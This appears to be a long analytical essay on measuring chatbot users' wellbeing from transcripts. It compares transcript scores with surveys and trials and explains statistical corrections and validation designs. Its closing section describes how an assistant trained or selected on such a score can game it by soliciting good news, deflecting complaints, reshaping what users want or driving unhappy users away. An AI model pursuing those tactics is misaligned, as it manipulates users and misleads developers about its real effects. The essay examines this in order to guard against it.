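In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders described telling language models things they kept from other people. One found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with a model than with a therapist or GP. The participants already used language models for their mental health, so we can learn little from them about people who would never do so. Alsaad and colleagues' participants may be closer to the general public. On average, those who imagined talking to a doctor in person were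 more willing to disclose than those who imagined a chatbot.

People sometimes report even their worst thoughts on a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, 60.6% of the Ash users reported at least some suicidal thoughts. In Ganesan and colleagues' study, people mentioned such thoughts in fewer than 6% of paragraphs about their depression. The two groups were very different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the questionnaire has the advantage that everyone is asked about suicidal thoughts.

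The argument is therefore right about some people. It is a good reason to take a clear statement in a chat seriously even when it contradicts the person's answers on a form, but a much weaker reason to replace the form. Lucas and colleagues' virtual interviewer asked every soldier about every symptom, whereas an assistant helping with a CV usually doesn't ask about nightmares. People may also be open because they believe nobody is watching, and that belief could weaken once they learn that a model is scoring their conversations.

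### Who comes back

*Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two American trials of smartphone apps for depression and found that people who weren't improving stopped answering questionnaires sooner. Of the 2,201 participants, 1,108 completed only the initial questionnaires. They had been slightly more depressed at the start, with an average PHQ-9 score of 14.4, compared with 13.9 for the rest.

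Among people who continued, the researchers compared those whose scores had improved by at least 5 points with those whose scores hadn't. Half of the improvers were still completing the PHQ-9 after 70 days, compared with 49 days for the others. At any given time, improvers were about 22% less likely to stop than the others.

Staying longer could explain part of the improvement, because the researchers classified people by their last score and scores tended to fall during the trials. Hamitouche and colleagues also point out that some who left early may have got better later. But average scores fell by only about a quarter of a point a week, so the extra three weeks would not have moved many people past a 5-point threshold.

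The same pattern may not hold for chats, because people open a chatbot when they want something from it, whereas answering a questionnaire is a chore. The closest evidence comes from *The Use and Effectiveness of Mobile Apps for Depression*, which measured how often people used two of the same apps. Of the 420 people assigned to them, 243 never downloaded their app. Among those who used one, whether worse-off people used it more depended on how "worse off" was defined. People with more severe depression at the start used it less, by about 21% for each standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average). But people whose problems interfered more with their daily lives used it more, by 27% to 30%.

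Other trials have found different patterns in who drops out. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, those missing a month later had started with higher PHQ-9 scores than those who stayed (9.57 against 7.03). More people had also left the chatbot group than the control group, so the product may have affected who remained. In *Self-Help for Depression via E-mail*, people with a history of depression were more likely to complete the final questionnaire. *The Effectiveness of Fully Automated Digital Interventions in Promoting Mental Well-Being*, a review, found an average dropout rate of 37%. Five of the studies it covered found no difference in initial wellbeing between those who left and those who stayed, and one found that those who left had started with lower wellbeing.

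All of these studies followed people who had signed up for help with their mental health. There seems to be no comparable study of whether users of a general assistant come back more often when their lives improve or when they get worse. Either is plausible. Ruth stopped chatting once she had a job offer, and a user who becomes lonelier may chat every night. But someone who becomes depressed may stop doing most things, including chatting.

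Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 300 improve, 200 get worse and 500 stay the same. Among those whose lives have changed and who return to the chat, half mention the change. The table shows what the transcripts would contain under two patterns of return.

| | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| All users whose lives changed | 300 | 200 |
| Improvers return more: users who return | 180 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
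| Improvers return more: users who mention the change | 90 | 30 |
| Decliners return more: users who return | 60 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| Decliners return more: users who mention the change | 30 | 60 |

In truth, three people improved for every two who got worse. If improvers return more, the transcripts show three improvements for every decline. If decliners return more, they show two declines for every improvement. The judge has read every transcript correctly in both cases. The general relation is:

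visible ratio = true ratio × (improvers' return rate / decliners' return rate) × (improvers' mention rate / decliners' mention rate)

With the numbers above, this gives 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3 in one case and 1.5 × ⅓ × 1 = 0.5 in the other. The errors can also cancel by chance. If improvers return twice as often as decliners but are half as likely to mention the change, the ratio in the transcripts matches the true ratio.

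The developer couldn't detect the problem from the overall number of returning users. If 50% of the unchanged users return in the first case and 62% in the second, the developer sees 490 returning users both times. If the two cases were two versions of an assistant in an A/B test, the developer would conclude that one version was much better for people, although the same numbers of users improved and got worse with both. Restricting the analysis to users who stayed wouldn't help either, since the misleading counts already come only from them.

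To correct the figures, the developer needs to know how the people who left are doing. *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts* reports why people dropped out of its trial. Of 21 people who did, three had recovered, two had gone into a psychiatric hospital, and eight gave no reason. Those who had recovered and those in hospital would look the same in a chat log, because both groups would have stopped writing.

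## Surveys and trials that measured life outside the chat

Researchers can send users a questionnaire even after they stop chatting, and can ask about things people rarely type into a chat, such as how many people they saw that day. Several teams have surveyed users about their lives and compared the answers with how they use AI. Others have randomly assigned people to use AI differently or to stop using it. Readers can ask of each study whether someone who had seen only the transcripts would have reached the same conclusion.

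### Claude users over six months

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked them about their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt, and how well they knew their own views and the reasons for them. It compared their answers with records of their Claude use, and an AI interviewed many of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that just under 70% said life was going well or very well, which is close to the figure for the general public.

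On Claude.ai, the number of minutes, days and conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four wellbeing scores. The heaviest 1% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the company's 47-page report. But 1% of the sample is about 22 people, so the comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference.

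How deliberately people used AI was more informative. Anthropic asked people whether their AI use was a considered choice and whether they could control it. Those who scored higher also scored higher on self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would produce correlations like these. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships held up fairly well and the other two weakened.

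The strongest link may also arise partly because the questions overlap. Someone who says they know their own mind will probably also say they use AI by choice. The link with relationships is more interesting. Anthropic suggests that people who feel disconnected may open the chat without thinking when they could have asked a friend.

A model judge would have trouble detecting any of this from a transcript. A request for a pasta recipe can look the same whether the user deliberately chose to ask or opens the app whenever he is bored. In the survey, 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need, but users have little reason to mention this to the assistant.

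Some features of the conversations did correlate with how capable people felt. Those who felt more capable used Claude more for work and more often handed it whole tasks instead of working through them together. They were less hostile to Claude and received fewer sycophantic replies. Men who used Claude more for emotional support tended to feel less capable. A judge could detect all of these signs, but using them to compare versions of an assistant is risky. If a new version encouraged people to hand over whole tasks, its users would look more capable even if they weren't.

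The study also allows a rough comparison between the assistant's conduct and users' lives. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. A developer that scored only the assistant's conduct would have recorded a large improvement. Over the same months, people's life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships did not change significantly, and their sense of capability fell. These results don't show that reducing sycophancy is pointless, because most conversations had no such replies to begin with, the benefit may take longer to appear, and the study had no comparison group.

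The fall in capability was small, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. If about one person in eleven dropped by a full point and everyone else stayed the same, the average would fall by that much. The fall was 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall, and many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less able. Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, so the change may be different among those who didn't.

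Capability is hard to measure even by interviewing people. Of 535 people interviewed about their skills, 80% said they had improved or gained a skill, and 15% said a skill had got worse. Yet those who reported a decline did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests they may count what they can do with AI as part of their own capability. About 69% of the new skills people described depended on AI in some way.

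Suppose someone builds a working app with Claude. The transcript shows the app, and he says on a questionnaire that he has learned to build apps, but neither shows whether he could fix the app on his own. Only a test without Claude would show that, and Anthropic did not give one.

The questionnaire itself has a weakness. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese account, gives its internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, as 0.60 to 0.69. Alpha is higher when the questions in a scale rise and fall together, and researchers often treat it as an estimate of reliability. Noise in two measures weakens the correlation between them:

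observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If both scales had a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.55 would appear as 0.36. The same problem would affect any check of a transcript score against this questionnaire, because even a score that matched each user's satisfaction exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.81 (√0.65) with the answers. Anthropic wrote the questions itself. Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, as saying that validated measures would have been fairly easy to use.

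### Companion users on Character.AI

Character.AI is a platform where people chat with characters, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it. They measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. They also collected 464,687 messages from chats that 237 participants donated.

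The researchers identified companionship in three ways. They asked people their main reason for using chatbots, and had a language model classify first how people described their relationship with the characters and then the conversations they donated. The table shows how each measure related to wellbeing and to people's social networks, meaning the number of friends and relatives they were close to.

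| Source of the companionship measure | How common it was | Link with wellbeing | Link with size of social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | 11.8% of users | −0.48 | −0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Description of the relationship | 51.0% of users | −0.32 | −0.03 (p = 0.056) |
| Donated chats | 92.9% of donors, at least once | −0.27 | 0.00 (p = 0.97) |

The sizes of the coefficients can't be compared between rows, because the first two measures divide people into two groups and the third is the share of a person's conversations. But all three measures are linked to wellbeing in the same direction. This is one of the better results for transcripts, because someone who had only the chats could have correctly concluded that people with a larger share of companionship conversations were worse off on average.

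The chats were less useful for finding out who was isolated. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for chatting, but the share of companionship in their chats showed no such link. With only 237 donors, the analysis could easily have missed a link as weak as the one in the survey. Still, when the researchers analysed companionship chats and social networks together, the coefficient was 0.76 for networks and −0.27 for chats. Social networks were the better clue to how people were doing, but a developer would have had to ask users about them.

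Role-play makes these transcripts especially hard to interpret. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions, and people sought emotional or social support in 80.3%. A judge that attributed every plea for comfort to the user rather than to a character would overestimate how many users are in distress.

The results for heavy use also differed between surveys and transcripts. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing in the two survey analyses (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), but there was no significant link in the analysis of donated chats (−0.08, p = 0.43). The way the researchers measured intensity may be part of the reason. Their scale covered how far chatbots were part of people's daily lives and whether they took pride in using them, and cheerful people may agree with such statements more readily.

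Zhang and colleagues point out that people with lower wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so these findings don't show that the companionship makes people unhappy.

### The same people a year later

Following people over time can help with this problem. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went back to 1,182 Character.AI users about a year after their first survey, and 439 answered. Much of the dropout had an ordinary cause, since about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the site used to recruit them.

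The people who came back had reported lower wellbeing in the first survey than those who didn't, and had used chatbots less intensively. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the trials of depression apps, where people who weren't improving left sooner. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results for the differences they had measured, but acknowledge that this can't remove bias from unmeasured ones.

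Of the 439 people who answered the survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots. A study of that month's transcripts would leave them out. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, so over a year the transcripts would increasingly come from heavy users.

The title of the study says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, which is stronger than the evidence. How people used chatbots in the first survey had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later, once the researchers allowed for their initial wellbeing and their current use. The links they did find run through what people were doing at the time of the second survey. Those using chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives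 the link through in-person contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced in-person contact, which is a very small difference. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current use and wellbeing, so it is unclear which changed first. Chatting may have taken time away from friends, but someone whose friends had moved away may equally have started chatting more.

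Transcripts often don't show how much in-person contact a user has. A woman who talks to a character for two hours on a Saturday may have cancelled dinner to do it, or she may have had no plans, and the conversation could be equally warm either way.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues could say more about cause because they randomly assigned people to give up AI for either fourteen days or one. Their 625 participants were American ChatGPT users who normally spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

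Over the period, participants answered five surveys about loneliness and wellbeing, and short daily questionnaires about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing and working. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The two-week group also reported more support from others (0.10) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18). The evidence that they spent more time socializing is less certain, because the average difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups grew significantly over the two weeks.

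An effect of 0.10 is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the other group about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The trial found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was somewhat larger (0.16), but only 442 people answered that survey.

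There are two reasons for caution. First, participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected. The researchers had the other group give it up for a day partly to reduce this problem, and a general wish to give pleasing answers should have raised the mood scores too. Second, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The gap may be due to payment, since people in the two-week group could earn $80 by following the rules and those in the one-day group less than $6. An analysis that gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts produced similar results.

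This trial is especially relevant to transcripts because most participants weren't using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they couldn't use AI, some participants described getting recipes from their families or working through ideas with colleagues instead. About 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would have got from AI, and 19% described seeking more interaction in general. The largest share, 42%, noticed little or no change.

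On a day when AI is available, a man might ask it for a recipe for his grandmother's kind of lentil soup, get a good one and say thanks. A judge reading the transcript would correctly find a satisfied user and no sign of loneliness in the text. But the transcript can't show that he would otherwise have phoned his mother. If the trial's finding is correct, missing calls like this one add up to a slightly lonelier life, and even a perfect reader of every conversation would have no evidence of it.

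The usage figures wouldn't reveal this either, since people who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from the break. The benefit was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, perhaps because it had become a bigger part of their routines.

A developer with millions of users might be able to detect such a small effect by running a large enough test. Suppose a new version of an assistant makes people lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, and a transcript score correlates 0.3 with loneliness. If the score changes only because loneliness changes, it will change by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. An A/B test would need about 17,000 people in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If the developer could measure loneliness directly, about 1,600 in each would be enough.

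For a large company, 17,000 people is a small sample, but something else could move the score just as far. If the score only records whether a user mentions feeling lonely, and 10% do so with the old version, a slightly friendlier greeting could plausibly raise that to 11%, a change of about 0.03 standard deviations.

### Trials in which everyone chats

Developers more often want to know which kind of assistant or conversation is better for users than how taking AI away affects people who already use it. To compare different kinds, the four-week trial in which OpenAI and MIT Media Lab also tested their classifiers assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. It measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

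Participants assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Someone reading the transcripts could easily have expected more dependence, because the personal conversations contained more emotional cues than the practical ones. Among heavy users, practical topics were associated with greater dependence. People asked by a researcher to talk about a treasured memory may differ from people who choose to, but the result is a good reason not to treat emotional talk as a measure of attachment.

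Using the chatbot by voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent on it than using text, but the advantage shrank among those who used it most. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and saw others less, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

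In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for about 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and about three-quarters later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it.

In the British trial, people commonly did what the chatbot suggested and were no happier a few weeks later. Some may have gained while others lost, which an average would hide, or the benefits may take longer than three weeks to appear. Still, the result complicates one of the most convincing things a transcript can contain, a user's report of having acted on the assistant's advice. If a user returns and writes, "I talked to my manager like you said," the message is evidence that the assistant influenced the user. A developer would need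 separate evidence that the influence was good before counting it as an improvement in the user's working life.

### Self-report and records

The surveys by Anthropic and the Character.AI researchers covered six months to a year of ordinary use, but they can't separate the effects of AI from differences between the people who use it in different ways. The trials can, but only over a few weeks, and being paid to give up AI for two weeks isn't the same as never having had it. Zhao and colleagues also found that people felt more competent and more in control two weeks after the break ended, but not when it ended. If effects can appear that late, a short trial will miss some of them.

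Nearly all the outcomes in both kinds of study are self-reported, including how many friends people had seen. The exceptions are the records of AI use from the usage logs and the browser extension.

Records of work, health or education would be a better check, but none of these studies used them. The June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) links a survey to Claude usage. The people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. These are only expectations, but payroll data in a year or two could show whether they were right. Among the developers' own projects, OpenAI's learning study in Estonia comes closest to using such records, because schools there can add exam results.

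## Correcting transcript scores with a surveyed sample

Questionnaires and records are better evidence about people's lives than transcript scores, but they usually cover few users. A developer can score everyone's transcripts, survey a random sample of users, and use the answers to estimate how wrong the scores are on average.

### How the correction works

Suppose a developer has 100,000 users, and a judge estimates their average PHQ-9 score at 8.0. The developer gives the questionnaire to 1,000 of them, picked at random. The judge's estimates for these people average 8.1, but the scores from their own answers average 9.6, so the judge's estimates are 1.5 points too low on average. Adding 1.5 to the average for all users gives a corrected estimate of 9.5.

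Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method:

corrected average = F(all) − [F(surveyed) − Y(surveyed)]

F(all) is the average transcript score of all users, F(surveyed) is the average transcript score of the people surveyed, and Y(surveyed) is the average of their survey answers. The part in brackets is the judge's average error, which the paper calls the rectifier. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of this error, so the corrected average is unbiased too, however bad the judge is. In every application in the paper, from counting spiral galaxies to measuring deforestation, treating the predictions as true without this correction gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

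*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used this method's formula since the 1970s, before it was called PPI.

The survey alone would have given an estimate of 9.6, which is also unbiased. The transcript scores help by showing how the sample differs from users in general. The surveyed users sounded slightly more depressed (8.1 against 8.0), probably by chance, so the formula subtracts 0.1 from the survey estimate.

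If the judge is poor, that adjustment is mostly noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ:

corrected average = Y(surveyed) + λ × [F(all) − F(surveyed)]

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the transcripts. When the developer scores far more users than it surveys, the best λ is the slope of the line that best predicts users' answers from their scores.

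### How much the scores add

With the best weight and a very large number of scored users, the variance of the estimate is about (1 − r²) times that of the survey alone, where r is the correlation between scores and survey answers. An ordinary survey would need about 1/(1 − r²) times as many users to match that variance.

| Correlation with the questionnaire | Variance compared with the survey alone | Size of an equally precise survey, if 1,000 people answer |
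|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 98% | 1,020 |
| 0.37 | 86% | 1,160 |
| 0.67 | 55% | 1,800 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 5,300 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that for before-and-after comparisons, the gain depends on the correlation between the changes. The Ash model reached 0.67 for people's level of depression, and a rough calculation from that figure gives 0.37 for change between two dates. A developer that wants to know whether users are improving should therefore expect something closer to 1,160 than to 1,800.

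The weight matters most for weak scores. If scores and answers are equally spread out, the original method with λ = 1 does better than the survey alone only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.37, it would raise the variance by 26%. The tuned version can also do slightly worse than the survey alone when the sample is tiny or the scores are uninformative, because it estimates λ from the same few answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves this for data that follow a bell curve. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) give the threshold for improvement as r greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people surveyed. At r = 0.13, the developer would need more than 61 answers for the scores to help.

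*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why accuracy about individuals matters even when the aim is an average. Shuffling the scores randomly among the users would leave the average unchanged, but the scores would no longer show whether the surveyed people were unusual. Wang and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that use a person's earlier answers to predict how that person will respond. The twins could reproduce average results from behavioural studies but revealed little about who differed from the average, so they did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers needed to ask.

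Model ratings save more human reviews or questionnaires when the answer is in the text. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers a model whose ratings account for 70% of the variation in human ratings. Combining 2,000 model ratings with 65 human reviews works out to the same precision as 200 human reviews alone. The same calculation requires about 115 questionnaires at the Ash model's correlation and about 175 at a correlation of 0.37.

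### What breaks the correction

The method needs a random sample of users, but a developer can only send random invitations. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the correction fits the people who answered rather than users as a whole. The developer can partly address this by checking whether people who ignored the survey had gloomier chats and, if so, giving more weight to respondents whose chats were similarly gloomy.

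Reweighting survey answers by transcript can't correct for differences that don't appear in the chats. Suppose 20% of a group of users with very similar transcripts are depressed, and depressed users answer the survey half as often as the others. Only about 11% of the answers will come from depressed users, and reweighting won't bring that figure back to 20% because the transcripts are so similar. Song and colleagues point out that this kind of missing data biases every method they tested, including the survey on its own.

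Using the same correction for two versions of an assistant is a subtler mistake. In the earlier invented example, 30% of the current version's users slept badly and the judge flagged 6%, so the correction is 24 percentage points. The judge flagged only 3.6% of the brisker version's users. Adding 24 points to that gives 27.6%, which makes the brisker version look better even though 36% of its users slept badly.

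The developer can solve this by surveying users of each version and correcting each version's scores separately. Pooling the two groups' answers wouldn't work, because the developer would still add the same number to both versions' scores, leaving the difference between them unchanged. Mozer shows that the bias equals the difference between the judge's average errors in the two groups, and that surveying more people doesn't change it.

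Corrections also go out of date. Mozer notes that companies often update language models without notice, so a developer might score the surveyed users with one model and everyone else with another. The developer can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the judge, but users change too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated chatbot sessions, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and volunteered more about themselves, whichever version they used. A correction from users' first month may therefore be wrong by their sixth, even if the assistant and the judge haven't changed.

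If a developer trains the judge on the survey answers and then uses the same answers to correct it, the judge's errors will look too small. Song and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals were too narrow. One remedy is to split the respondents into groups and score each group with a judge trained only on the other groups' answers.

This correction doesn't make the scores more accurate about individuals. If the judge gives Ruth a 12, adding 1.5 makes it 13.5, but everyone else's score rises by 1.5 too, so the correction adds no information about Ruth herself, such as whether she is sleeping.

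### Designing a validation study

A good study would randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and follow them for perhaps six months. On the day of assignment, before anyone has tried the new version, the researchers would draw a random sample from each group and send those people a first questionnaire. They would survey the same people again after three and six months, whether or not they still used the assistant.

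The first questionnaire is worth including. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answers would make 1,000 people in each group as informative as about 2,800 surveyed only at the end. Also adjusting for transcript scores that correlate at 0.67 with the final answers could raise that to about 3,600, if the judge's errors were unrelated to the earlier answers. The scores may add less in practice. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment on a technology platform in which a language model predicted the outcome from people's earlier activity. Its predictions added little once the researchers knew each person's earlier value of that outcome.

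With a first questionnaire, about 570 people per version, rather than the 1,600 calculated earlier, would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations if they all kept answering. Results from small groups can be misleading. For example, the four-week ChatGPT trial divided 981 people among several combinations of chatbot and topic. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the trial's updated report found no significant effects of these assignments on the outcomes, so the slight rise in loneliness among people given personal topics may have been chance. The same paper recommends deciding in advance what would count as an adverse change, and why.

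People who leave have no recent transcripts to score, so researchers need to estimate their average separately. If 40% of a group has left, the researchers can estimate the average for the remaining 60% from both scores and survey answers, and the average for the leavers from the survey alone, then weight the two averages by 60% and 40%. They should also survey leavers at a slightly higher rate than the rest of the group, because there are no scores to make up for a small sample. Any money for reminders and larger payments is probably best spent on leavers too.

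The questionnaire could change what people say to the assistant, for example by reminding them that they sleep badly. Because the researchers choose whom to survey at random, they can check this by comparing the transcripts of surveyed and unsurveyed users.

The main test is whether the uncorrected transcript scores would have given the right difference between the versions, which they would if the judge's average error were the same in both groups. A score can pass this test in one experiment and fail it in the next, for example because the new version is chattier or better at spreadsheets. To be trusted without correction, a score would need to predict the measured difference in many experiments, including some in which the assistant made people worse off.

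In the first few experiments, a survey large enough to show that the errors match to within 0.1 standard deviations is also large enough, once combined with the scores, to measure an effect of that size. The developer therefore saves money only in later experiments, if the score's record is good enough to justify surveying less.

Mozer suggests a cheaper check, looking for an effect where there can't be one. The judge could estimate from the new chats how well people slept in the month before the experiment. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should have slept about equally well then. If the judge estimates that users of the warmer version slept worse, that version has changed what people mention.

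### Current proposals

Several researchers have called for studies that connect conversations with outcomes. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work in psychiatry, argue that transcripts alone are not enough to judge whether a chatbot is safe for people's mental health. They observe that the patients at highest risk are sometimes "the ones who say the least", while someone whose speech is hard to follow may be no danger to anyone.

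Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians file brief reports when they suspect a chatbot played a part in an episode of illness, and invite the patient to donate the transcripts. If the patient consents, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. These patients could also take part in supervised experiments with low-risk changes to a chatbot, such as how sycophantic it is or how it ends a difficult conversation. For quicker results, the team would ask people after a short chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, and then find out how they slept that night.

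Health records have a big advantage over questionnaires because they continue after a person stops chatting or answering surveys. But clinicians' reports would cover only people who reached a clinician and whose chatbot use came up. Morrin and colleagues hope to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators", which would also require records from users who had no such episode. A random survey of 1,000 people would be too small, since it would find only about one case of an event that happens to one user in a thousand.

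Mitchell and colleagues also want researchers to collect conversations together with measured outcomes. They propose treating the assistant as an intervention and measuring its effects on people. To gather long-term data, they recommend combining randomized trials, field studies of ordinary use, and simulated users, because each method has its own weaknesses. For example, people in a trial may behave differently because they know someone is recording them, and simulated users become unrealistic over long periods.

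A developer could combine the first two fairly easily by running a randomized trial among its ordinary users. Outside researchers mostly can't, because companies own most of the long-term conversation data. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that many of the available scales and markers have a Western bias, which is a good reason to survey enough people in each country to correct that country's scores separately.

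### Simply asking users

All these designs depend on asking people how they are, and a developer could do that without scoring any transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 users estimates the average PHQ-9 score to within about 0.4 points, if scores have a standard deviation of 6. The precision is practically the same for a product with 100,000 users as for one with 100 million.

Scoring transcripts may not save money. Suppose each completed questionnaire costs $10. At a correlation of 0.67, scoring saves 800 questionnaires, or $8,000. At 0.37, it saves 160, or $1,600. If scoring a user's transcripts costs ten cents, scoring 100,000 users costs $10,000, which is more than either saving.

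Surveys have drawbacks besides the payments. Song and colleagues note that good survey responses are becoming harder to obtain, and people who are doing badly may be the first to stop answering. A developer that asks about suicidal thoughts also needs a plan for responding to someone who reports them. A survey every three months would miss a harmful update that lasted two weeks. Transcript scores could give an early sign of a change and prompt an extra survey.

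The scores would be more valuable if the outside measurement were expensive. If the developer used $200 clinical interviews instead of questionnaires, and the scores correlated 0.67 with the clinicians' ratings, 1,000 interviews combined with the scores would give the same precision as 1,800 interviews alone and save $160,000.

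## What happens when a model is trained or selected on the score

A developer that scores transcripts every month will want the scores to go up. An assistant can raise them without helping its users, and most ways of doing this look like ordinary politeness.

### How scores can rise when lives don't improve

An assistant that asks people what went well this week will hear about more good things, because nearly everyone can think of something. If it ends each chat by praising the user's progress, the user's last message will often be a thank-you. It can discourage complaints, since a user who mentions a bad night and gets sympathy, a list of resources and a cheerful goodbye has little reason to say more. It can also avoid hard subjects, for example by returning to a user's CV whenever she brings up her sleep.

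Besides changing what people say, an assistant can change what they want. If it persuades a lonely man that friendships are more trouble than they are worth, he may truthfully say that he is content, both in the chat and on a questionnaire. Finally, an assistant can raise the average score by driving away unhappy users.

An invented example shows how these effects add up. A developer gives two versions of an assistant to 1,000 users each, and a judge labels each user's transcripts "improving" or "not improving". With each version, life gets better for 300 people, stays the same for 400 and gets worse for 300. Those whose lives improve gain one point on a ten-point life satisfaction scale and those whose lives get worse lose one, so average satisfaction does not change. The new version asks for good news and moves quickly past complaints, and 100 of the people whose lives are getting worse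 stop using it.

| How life went | Rated "improving", old version | Rated "improving", new version |
|---|---|---|
| Got better | 210 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Stayed the same | 140 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Got worse | 50 of 300 | 55 of 200 |
| Everyone still chatting | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 495 of 900 (55%) |

The departures alone would have raised the share from 40% to about 43%. The rest of the rise came from what the remaining users said. A survey would reveal the problem only if it included the people who left. Among the 900 still using the new version, satisfaction rose by an average of 0.11 points, which a hopeful developer could take as modest confirmation.

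The survey also has to be precise. If the 15-point rise were real and 150 more people per 1,000 had gained a point, average satisfaction would be 0.15 points higher. With a standard deviation of 2 points, surveying all 1,000 people in each group once gives a margin of error of about 0.18 points, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out a gain of that size. Adjusting for an earlier questionnaire that correlates 0.8 with the later one would reduce the margin to about 0.11.

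### Training and selection

A developer can cause such a rise by training on the score or by using it to choose between versions. In training, if replies that ask users for good news happen to score better, the model will ask more often, even if it has no plan to do so and no representation of the judge.

A developer that releases the highest-scoring of twenty versions of a model can unintentionally favour those that draw out more good news from users, even if it built them all for unrelated reasons, such as speed.

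The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the versions' real effects on users' lives have a standard deviation of 1 point, their effects on how rosy the transcripts sound have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated and follow bell curves. The best of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead over the average version is:

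1.87 × √(1² + 2²) ≈ 4.2 points

Real effects make up one fifth of the variance in scores, so about 0.8 points of the lead are real and 3.3 come from rosier talk. The developer has still done users some good by choosing this version, but it will believe the benefit is five times as large as it is.

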